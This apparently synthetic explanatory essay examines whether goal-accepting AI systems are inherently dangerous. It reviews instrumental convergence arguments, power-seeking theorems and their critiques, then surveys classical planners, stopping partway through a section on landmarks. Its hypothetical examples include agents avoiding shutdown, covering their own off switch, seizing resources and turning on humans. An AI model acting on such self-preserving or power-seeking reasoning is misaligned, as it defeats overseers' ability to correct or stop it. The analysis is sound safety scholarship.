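# Whether systems that accept arbitrary goals are inherently dangerous agents

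## What it means to accept any goal, and why that might be dangerous

A goal-accepting system is a computer program that takes its goal as an input, so a user can change the goal without rebuilding the program. Google Maps, for example, accepts any address on the map and finds a way to get there, and nobody fears it. Language-model agents accept goals in plain language, such as winning a game or making money. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes agents in which a language model plans how to achieve the user's goal, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it as feedback comes in. Some researchers think such agents, once capable enough, would be dangerous with almost any goal.

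One difference between the two programs is what happens after the calculation. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces an argument that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based on this difference. A "tool" calculates which action scores best and displays the result, while an "agent" makes the same calculation and executes the action. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool. Commenters replied that a tool is easy to turn into an agent and that people will want agents because they are faster; one already had a robot cleaning the living room. Both sides seem right. A given program is much safer if it doesn't execute the actions it selects, but people probably won't limit themselves to building tools.

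### States, actions, plans and models

The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* define a planning domain as Σ = (S, A, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions, both of them finite. The prediction function γ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The function has no value where an action is impossible. S, A and γ make up the system's model, which describes the possible states and what each action changes. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible in the state produced by the one before. *2.1.1 Problem Formulation*, from LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, adds the goal, which is a set of states. The planner has to find a finite sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to any state in that set.

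A simple example is a robot that can carry a parcel between two rooms, A and B. There are six possible states, because the robot can be in either room and the parcel can be in A, in B or in the robot's gripper. The robot can move to the other room, pick the parcel up or put it down. Robot and parcel both start in A. Given the goal "the parcel is in B", a planning program returns three actions: pick up, move, put down. Given the goal "the robot is in B", the same program returns only one action, move.

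If the model also includes a clock, a power switch and a prediction that a caretaker will cut the power after the second action unless something covers the switch, and the robot is able to cover it, the three-step parcel plan fails. The shortest plan that works has four steps, one of which is covering the switch. The planner adds this step because the goal takes more than two actions, the model predicts the power cut and the robot can prevent it. No one programmed the robot to preserve itself. If any one of these three conditions were missing, the planner would leave the step out. For the goal "the robot is in B", it still returns a single move, since the power lasts long enough. In the original six-state model, no plan for any goal can include the switch, just as a chess program whose states are board positions cannot include its power cord in its search.

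### Accepting a goal, training toward one and holding one

People say that a system "has a goal" in at least three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The parcel planner accepts goals. Type in a new one and it searches again, and the old goal leaves nothing behind.

Training a system toward a goal differs from building one that accepts goals from its users. Developers adjust a network until its behaviour earns a high score on some measure of reward, but the finished network may contain nothing that corresponds to that measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When placed where keys were plentiful, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. It had no input through which a user could tell it to open them. A language model can be trained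 toward one goal and asked by a user to pursue another, and its behaviour depends on both.

Holding a goal means keeping it over time and acting to protect it. The standard example comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who imagined a robot whose only goal was to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he predicted that the robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

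The chess robot is close to the opposite of a goal-accepting system, because it resists a new goal, while a route planner accepts a new destination halfway through the journey. So a warning about systems that hold goals does not automatically apply to systems that accept them. It must still hold when restated for a system that has a goal only while it works on a task. The restated warning barely applies to a route search that lasts a second. It could apply to an agent that spends a day on one instruction, because being switched off or running out of money could interfere with the task.

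### The argument from arbitrary goals to danger

Omohundro first set out the argument at length in a paper that he posted in late 2007 and published in February 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual philosophical form four years later. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People could build a highly capable system with almost any final goal, including a trivial one.
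2. Certain means help with most final goals. They include staying in operation, keeping the goal intact, reasoning better and acquiring resources.
3. A capable system will find these means and use them, unless something in its goal or design counts against doing so.
4. Using them sets the system against people, who can switch it off or change its goal, and who own the resources.
5. A capable enough system would prevail in that conflict. A harmless-looking goal therefore does not make it safe.

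The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines "drives" as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro said that systems come under the same pressures whatever their goal and whether they are neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The example is a chess robot. It can't play chess when switched off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off. In the 2013 version, the robot would also rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors, because nothing in its utility function (the rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is) counts against robbery.

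Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you should try to stay on. The logic is simple, but a system can only plan around being turned off if its model includes that possibility and its effect on play, and an ordinary chess program's model doesn't. Omohundro answered that self-improvement would lead a system to model itself, because a system that can rewrite its own code has reason to study itself carefully first.

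Omohundro also needed a reason to treat every advanced system as maximising some utility function, and he found one in economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and others can exploit it. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect its own design would remove such flaws and end up close to the rational agent of economics textbooks. This step is weaker than it looks. Tarsney assumes utility maximisation in his own proofs but doubts that the threat of exploitation forces agents into it. Even Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, grants that an agent with incoherent beliefs may lose little if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them through clever bets.

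The first premise is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's paper, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so his definition doesn't include wisdom or kindness. The next two premises come from his instrumental convergence thesis: some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources.

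Even modest goals can be dangerous. An agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources after making them to recheck the count, so long as no other action had a higher expected value. An agent that only wants to calculate more decimals of pi might cooperate with people for years, then turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more decimals in a world without them.

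Bostrom hedges more than his popularisers do. His most dramatic conclusions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals. He allows that an agent that can't easily acquire resources, or can't easily use them, may find that getting more isn't worth the effort. He also says that competition between equally powerful agents complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands yet. And he dislikes the word "drive", because an agent can pursue something useful to its goals without having a drive to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return.

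The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* points out that a sensible plan has to beat the available alternatives, not just inaction. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but it makes no sense if another seller offers a ticket for $400. So to call resource-gathering convergent, one has to believe that, for most goals, no plan that avoids it would work better. The article treats the thesis as a claim about defaults, which designers can override with effort. It also says that a program generally won't treat more computing power as useful unless it represents itself as a program that does better with more. According to the article, no machine-learning system of 2016 met conditions of that sort, but this needs to be checked again for the agents of 2026.

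### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad objects that the argument conflates three claims. The weakest, which he calls Goal Realization, is that some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only this last claim supports the fear of extinction or takeover, but most of the existing arguments are for the weakest.

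Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary each month, but that is very different from seeking control of the world.

This argument carries over badly to the parcel planner. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because other values weigh against the money. The planner has no other values, so if the shortest working plan includes covering the switch, the planner returns that plan. A system that searches for the best route to a single explicit goal will pursue whatever is useful to that goal, provided its model includes the useful thing and the search finds it.

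Thorstad has a better case when it comes to language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself in a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run trials. GPT-4o refused the tumour plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can supply what the instruction left out. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would act as an agent with real tools, a long task and an obstacle in its path, since it gave up nothing by refusing in a chat window.

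Tarsney defends part of what Thorstad attacks, concluding that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal, where power means roughly the ability to achieve many different aims. But he also proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, which limits what the thesis can predict. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. On his account, the argument for catastrophe needs two further premises, that developers cannot be confident before release that they have trained out the tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent which valued power would endanger humanity. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Gallow, who also uses decision theory, is more sceptical. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power-seeking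 among them. Other researchers have proved theorems about what most goals favour, but these do not show which goals a particular system has.

### What "inherently dangerous" would require

If goal-accepting systems are inherently dangerous, the danger comes from accepting goals at all. A thief who asks an agent to empty someone's account creates danger, as does an operator who connects a clumsy planner to a chemical plant, but these dangers come from the thief and the planner's access. Supporting the claim therefore requires a case in which the danger remains even though the goal is harmless, the user means well and the permissions are ordinary. Omohundro chose chess as his example because he meant his argument to cover exactly that case.

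Read literally, the claim fails at once, because route planners accept goals and are not dangerous in this way. But a route planner accepts any destination, which is a good deal less than any goal. Nobody can ask it to make money. A program that could take that request would need a model with customers, prices and passwords in it, probably its own running costs too, and actions that affect them. Widening the range of goals may therefore force designers to widen the model and the range of actions, and danger could arrive with that breadth even if accepting goals is innocent in itself. Whether the three really do grow together is a factual matter, and systems built over the past seventy years bear on it. For each of them, the same particulars matter:

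- Which goals did it take, and in what form? A formula over a fixed list of facts leaves far less open than a sentence in English.
- What did its model hold? The telling entries are the system itself, its off switch and the people around it.
- What could it act on? A board position, a simulator and a live computer network offer very different openings.
- Where did it generalise, and where did it fail? A planner that loses its way after ten steps will not find a forty-step route to a bank vault.
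- Did common subgoals appear, such as staying in operation, gaining resources or keeping options open? If so, it matters whether the system derived them from its goal or whether designers or training put them there directly.
- Did it reach beyond what its users meant? Such overreach includes side effects, changes to things the goal does not mention. The covered power switch is one: the user asked only for a parcel in room B.

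## The theorem that retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) comes closest to proving that accepting many goals produces power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its input can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Systems that accept goals are retargetable to some degree, since changing the goal is meant to change what they choose. The theorem is roughly that a retargetable procedure will choose from the larger of two sets of outcomes for most of its inputs. An agent usually has to stay alive and keep its options open to reach the larger set, so they describe this as a tendency to seek power.

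### Pac-Man and the six utility functions

Their first example is a stripped-down game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he lives and can end the game at a cherry or an apple. The agent that controls him assigns a utility to each of these three outcomes and picks the highest. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to hand them out:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
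|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Death is best in two rows and survival in four. In any row where death is best, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. So every utility function that favours death has two rearranged versions that favour staying alive. This is true for any three different utilities.

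Pac-Man avoids the ghost in four of the rows because both pieces of fruit are on the right, not because any row includes a preference for staying alive for its own sake.

### The definitions and the counting proof

To state the general version, let Θ be the set of inputs the procedure accepts, and let θ be one of them, such as a utility function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. In the game, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. Write f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its input is θ. An input favours A if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), and favours B if f(A | θ) < f(B | θ).

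The *orbit* of θ is the set of all inputs in Θ that one can make by rearranging θ. The six rows of the table form a single orbit.

A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement, φ, turns every input favouring A into an input favouring B. In Pac-Man, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this.

A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n rearrangements φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every θ in the orbit that favours A:

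1. Each φᵢ·θ favours B.
2. Each φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ, so the procedure accepts it as an input.
3. Different rearrangements never lead to the same input. That is, φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j, even if θ′ is some other input that favours A.

By Theorem 3.6 of the paper, if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, every orbit contains at least n times as many inputs favouring B as inputs favouring A.

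The proof works by counting. Suppose k inputs in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k different inputs, because a rearrangement can always be undone and so never turns two different inputs into the same one. These new inputs all favour B, by condition 1, and are all in Θ, by condition 2. Applying φ₂ to the original k inputs gives another k, and so on up to φₙ. By condition 3, none of these batches overlap, so at least n × k inputs favour B. For Pac-Man, n and k are both 2, which gives the four surviving rows.

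The count fails without condition 3. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule for the same three outcomes where either swap turns every input favouring death into one favouring survival, but the two swaps sometimes produce the same input. Under this rule, three of the six inputs favour death and three favour survival.

The theorem covers agents that choose the best outcome, choose the worst one, pick at random among all outcomes above some threshold, or merely lean toward better outcomes. In general, it covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A, meaning n subsets that each match A when the outcomes are relabeled.

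### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning programs because points are rare.

Suppose that an agent gets a reward for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if it leaves the first room, because it can then see other rooms, carry other items and reach other scores. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises this reward will therefore leave. If a hundred times as many screens require leaving as don't, at least a hundred times as many reward functions favour leaving as staying.

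Most of those reward functions would look like random noise to a person, so the paper also considers simpler ones, each defined by four numbers, one for the value of each kind of item. The first room contains a key, and the other three kinds of item are elsewhere. At least three times as many of these simpler reward functions favour leaving the first room as favour staying.

The conclusion depends heavily on which outcomes one counts. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it starts by climbing down. An agent that attached rewards to first actions would usually pick one of the four fatal ones, whereas an agent that attached rewards to what happens later would usually climb down.

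For a learning program, the input θ is the reward function that developers use in training, and the decision procedure is the whole training process. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, never even gets the first key, so no reward for items can train it to leave the first room. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores far better, can probably learn to fetch many combinations of items. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods are more retargetable. They expect that once reinforcement learning (training by reward) is good enough, "trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world".

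The paper calls part of this reasoning speculation, which is fair because its analysis of learning in the full game is informal. Opening a door in a temple is also a very mild form of power-seeking.

### The 2021 theorem about optimal policies

The theorem grew out of an earlier one. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Tadepalli and three colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. Thorstad sets out the model behind the theorem. It defines the power of a state s as follows:

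Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward the best policy would collect starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. So a state has a lot of power if an agent could do well from there under many different reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

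If the paths available from one state include a copy of the paths available from another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. In one of the 2021 examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a slightly better connected room on the right, or shut down, which puts it in a single state that leads only back to itself. At least as many rearrangements favour going right as going left, and at least as many favour going left as shutting down. The 2022 theorem does not require the policy to be optimal, and it establishes the factor n, which was only a conjecture in the earlier paper.

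Thorstad objects that this result depends on representing shutdown as a single state. Suppose designers replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most rearrangements favour entering it over entering either room. Perhaps agents would go there, which would give engineers an easy fix. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would value Dreamland's states about equally because they are so similar, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

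This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the theorem as a forecast about agents in general. It is less of a problem for a planning program, because its designers have already listed its states, and that list determines how many of them the program can reach only by avoiding shutdown.

### How much the theorem proves

An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random will survive two times out of three. It satisfies the theorem trivially, because no input makes death more likely than survival, so there are no such inputs to rearrange. But it does not accept goals, and it isn't trying to survive. The "tendency" in the title is a ratio between two counts of inputs, and it exists because one set of outcomes is larger than the other.

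The random agent still needs some competence. In the Montezuma's Revenge version, it picks a final screen at random and then takes whatever actions lead there. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. So the theorem assumes that agents can bring about the outcomes they select, and it does not establish how much harm they would do on the way.

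Condition 2 is harder to meet. If Pac-Man's designers allow only the two inputs in which death is worth 10, both members of the orbit favour death and the theorem no longer applies. People are similarly selective about the goals they give to machines. Swapping some of the outcomes in a sensible request usually produces something no one would ask for, so the goals people specify are not closed under permutation.

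This need not make things safer, as the parcel robot shows. Its power goes off after two actions unless it covers the switch. Robot and parcel can be in six arrangements, and the robot can reach four of them within two actions. If each arrangement is a possible goal, only two of the six goals require it to cover the switch, so judging by the count alone, it should usually leave the switch uncovered. But those two are the only arrangements with the parcel in room B, and people want the robot to deliver parcels. The goals that users choose can be more or less biased toward self-preservation than the full set of possible goals.

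The count also changes if the designers add rooms to the model without changing the planner. With ten rooms, each one move away from every other, there are 110 arrangements. The robot can reach only 20 of them within two actions, and the other 90 require it to cover the switch.

Retargeting a system in training differs from retargeting it at run time. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. To get a different policy, developers change the reward and train again, whereas a planner only needs a new goal. The mathematics covers both kinds of retargeting, and they expect powerful planners to be retargetable too.

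Thorstad's best objection is probably that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he is honest by luck, because nobody assigned his values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a well-trained agent might reliably prefer shutting down to harming people, even if most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on.

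Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment. Showing that choosing a good reward function is hard would take a further argument.

These are good replies to a claim about trained agents, because neither theorem includes an account of how training produces values. They are weaker replies to a claim about planners, because good training doesn't rule out the swapped goal. A user can type it in, and the planner will search for a way to reach it. The outcome then depends on which goals users actually type, which no theorem about permutations can establish.

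Turner has expressed both confidence and caution about what such results show. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presented both theorems, and in it he wrote that he thought they gave reason to believe the stakes of aligning AI are high. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. But in an essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce networks that are best understood as optimising their reward. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli repeat the point and admit that they use the term "reward function" somewhat loosely.

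The 2021 theorem describes a trained network only if the network behaves optimally for some reward function. The 2022 theorem avoids this assumption by treating the whole training process as a function that takes in a reward and outputs behaviour. But applying it requires showing that a real training process is retargetable toward outcomes that involve power over people, and so far the proofs cover only toy cases.

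### From open options to taking resources

Keeping your options open is very different from taking things away from other people. Thorstad accuses the 2021 paper of "premise shifting" because its theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the fear of catastrophe requires agents that would seize control. The paper tries to connect the two by conjecturing that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

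Thorstad responds by citing Gallow, who also finds that advanced agents may favour preserving options. But disempowering humanity might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. A bias toward keeping options also differs from a bias toward making them as secure as possible. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only a few convergent values if one assumes little about the designers: preserving options, preserving current aims, and leaving less of the future to chance. Other considerations can outweigh these leanings, and they don't guarantee what a particular agent will do.

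*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already dealt with resources directly. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions. An agent acts in each region, and some actions consume resources while others produce them. The agent follows a strategy that maximizes the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's total utility. Suppose also that extracting resources from the region yields at least as many resources as it uses, and that the extracted resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without any outside resources. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere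 is greater than the most it could lose there. The agent can also trade, but it does so only while trading brings in more than taking would.

In the simplest example, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as there are enough 0s in those regions, it will burn every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

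This result is in one way better than the permutation theorems for assessing danger, because it describes what an agent with a particular goal would do under particular conditions, without averaging over goals. But much of the agent's greed comes from its goal, since every additional 1 is worth something. If you ask a planner to change a single bit from 0 to 1, the shortest plan is to burn one bit somewhere and stop.

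Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Their agent always finds the best strategy, which no real program can do in a complicated world. It also exists outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its death only crudely, for example with a rule that removes all its useful actions once certain regions reach certain states. Their model is therefore better evidence about resources than about survival.

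### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney thinks all these theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or its environment, so he looks for a more general version. In his account, an agent's power depends on which lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, it can bring about. He then considers an agent whose goals are generated at random, without favoring any outcome. Any pattern of utilities is possible, as long as the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

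If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, this agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a lot of extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival typically offers more lotteries than death, because a dead agent is stuck with one lottery, which a living agent could roughly match by doing nothing.

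Gallow objects to simple definitions of this kind. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful by definition, which is not very interesting. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent would give up for power. If an option extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will accept at least some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

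However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the ranking can then fail. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Option Y lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth can expect 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest can expect 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. The first agent therefore picks X and the second picks Y, so no definition of power can predict both choices without some information about the agents' goals.

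The ability to bring about any outcome would be better than both options, so the problem doesn't arise for near-absolute power. Even then, one agent's power doesn't have to reduce the others'. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different things and stop deferring to each other.

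### A prediction about models

The theorems predict that when a planner is given a wide range of goals in a model where some states keep more outcomes open than others, the same intermediate steps should turn up in its plans for many of those goals, even though no one asked for them. One can check this without knowing anything about the agent's inner life. In the ten-room parcel world, covering the switch should appear in the plans for 90 of the 110 arrangements, and in none of them if the designers leave the switch out of the model.

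Researchers have collected relevant evidence for decades, often for other reasons. Planning programs look for landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a given goal, and game-playing programs have used mobility, the number of legal moves available, as a rough sign of a good position. The prediction would be less plausible if planners with many different goals in such a model produced plans with nothing in common, or if their plans repeatedly included a step like covering the switch where it made no further outcomes reachable.

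## Domain-independent planners, from the General Problem Solver to LAMA

Domain-independent planners, programs that can plan in any formally described world, are the clearest examples of goal-accepting systems. Researchers have built them since the 1950s. For the past 25 years they have studied landmarks, conditions that every plan for a given goal must meet at some point, because planners can use them to search faster. This work makes it possible to check whether plans for different goals share intermediate steps, and which ones.

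### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, a 30-page account by Newell and Simon, followed in December 1958. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the vision behind the program as "a single computer program that could solve any problem" if given a suitable description of it. Writing that description turned out to be much of the work.

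GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the desired one, picked a difference between them, looked up an operator (an action or rule) that tends to reduce that kind of difference, and tried to apply it. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* calls the lookup list a table of connections.

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, used a small logic puzzle as a tour of the program. GPS had to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" by applying fixed rules. Means-ends analysis can solve it like this:

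1. R comes first in the starting statement and last in the target. The table connects a difference in order with a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". Applying it gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The left side now has an "if" where the target has an "or". Another rule rewrites "if A then B" as "not A or B". Here A is "not P", and the two nots cancel, which gives "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are still in the wrong order. Swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R", which matches the target, so the program stops.

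Every rule in this puzzle happened to be applicable when GPS needed it. When an operator can't be applied yet, GPS makes a new goal of changing the situation until it can, and starts the comparison again. In a standard example, a monkey wants bananas that are hanging out of reach. Climbing on a box would help, but the box is on the other side of the room, so moving the box becomes a goal, and then so does walking over to it. Moving the box was not part of the original goal, and planners have created intermediate goals of this sort from the start.

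Newell's guide also shows how much of GPS was general. The core of the program took up about 4,700 words of memory and dealt only with "objects" and "operators" in the abstract. Everything specific to one kind of problem went into a separate "task environment", which a programmer had to write. It included routines for comparing two objects, a ranking of the differences, a list of operators and the table of connections. This version had only two completed environments, one for logic, which took about 2,100 words, and one for Missionaries and Cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle, which took about 900. When GPS switched from one to the other, a routine first cleared the old environment so that its data could not interfere.

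In *GPS*, Ernst and Newell (1969) reported testing a later version of the program on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, parsing sentences, measuring water with jugs, and the monkey and the bananas. One of the tasks, finding a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, has no solution. The range was remarkable for the 1960s, but the problems were small, and the work aimed to widen the range rather than to solve harder problems.

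Their main difficulty was also the subject of Ernst and Newell's 1967 conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. A way of describing problems has to be general enough to cover many tasks but simple enough for the program's methods to work on, and these requirements conflict. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell concentrated increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of GPS and his other early programs.

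GPS acted only on symbols in memory. Neither of the two completed task environments described the computer GPS ran on, so none of its subgoals could concern the computer.

### STRIPS, PDDL and a robot in a hall

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planner whose way of describing actions most later planners inherited. A state is a list of the facts that are true, and any fact missing from the list is false. An action has three parts:

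- its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action is possible;
- its add list, the facts that the action makes true;
- its delete list, the facts that the action makes false.

To find the state that follows an action, the planner removes the facts the action deletes and then adds the facts it makes true. Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks (extended version)*, write this as s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺, where s is the old state, s′ the new state, eff⁻ the delete list and eff⁺ the add list. A goal is a set of facts, and a plan works if all of them are true in the final state.

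Suppose a household robot is in a hall. A key hangs on the wall, and the door to the study is locked. The owner might give the robot any of four goals, one in the hall and three in the study.

| Goal | Shortest plan | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The plant is watered | fill can, water plant | 2 |
| The lamp is on | take key, open door, enter study, switch on lamp | 4 |
| The window is shut | take key, open door, enter study, draw back curtain, shut window | 5 |
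| The cat is fed | take key, open door, enter study, pick up tin, open tin, fill bowl | 6 |

Most planners read such a model in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from 1998. In PDDL, opening the door looks like this:

```
(:action open-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (robot-in hall) (holding key) (locked door))
  :effect (and (open door) (not (locked door))))
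```

Before the action, the robot must be in the hall with the key, and the door must be locked. The add list contains the fact that becomes true afterwards, that the door is open, and the delete list contains the fact that stops being true, that the door is locked. A fuller version would replace "door" and "key" with variables, so that a single action could cover every door in a building.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that a PDDL description comes in two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the possible relations between them and the actions. The task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Changing the robot's goal means editing one line of the task file. A new kind of world needs a new domain file, but the planner's code stays the same, which is a big improvement on GPS.

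For a planner, "any goal" means any goal that can be stated using the facts in its model. The robot's model needs 13 facts that can change, such as "the can is full" and "the robot is in the study". Any non-empty set of them is a legal goal, so there are 8,191 goals, although some are impossible, such as being in both rooms at once. The owner can't ask for the cat to be happy or for the electricity bill to be lower unless somebody adds facts to the model that describe those things.

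### Searching with a heuristic that ignores deletions

A planner usually can't try every sequence of actions, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Most modern planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first.

The best-known way to get an estimate is to ignore the delete lists. In this relaxed problem, once a fact is true, it stays true. A robot that walks from the hall to the study is then in both rooms, and a locked door that has been opened is both open and locked.

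For the robot in the hall, the planner calculates in layers, one for each round of actions. After one round, the key can be in the robot's hand and the can full. After two, the door can be open and the plant watered, and after three, the robot can be in the study. After four, the lamp can be on, the curtain drawn back and the tin in the robot's hand. The window takes five rounds and the cat six. If a round adds no new facts, no later round will either, so the process ends quickly. The planner then works backwards from the goal through the layers, picking actions that supply what it needs, and uses the number of actions as its estimate.

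The estimate is exact for all four goals in the table, but it can be too low for other goals. If the owner wants the lamp on and the robot back in the hall, a real plan takes five actions, because the robot has to walk back. A relaxed plan takes four, because the robot still counts as being in the hall after it leaves.

Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel built this idea into a planner called FF. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) reports that FF performed best of the fully automated systems at the 2000 International Planning Competition, a regular contest in which planners receive the same problems in PDDL. FF's heuristic remained in use long afterwards, including in Richter and Westphal's planner LAMA, which won the 2008 contest's main track for planners that need not find the best plan.

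### Landmarks and LAMA

LAMA adds a second heuristic based on landmarks, which are facts that are true at some point in every plan for a goal. Facts in the initial state and in the goal are trivially landmarks, so the useful ones are those in between.

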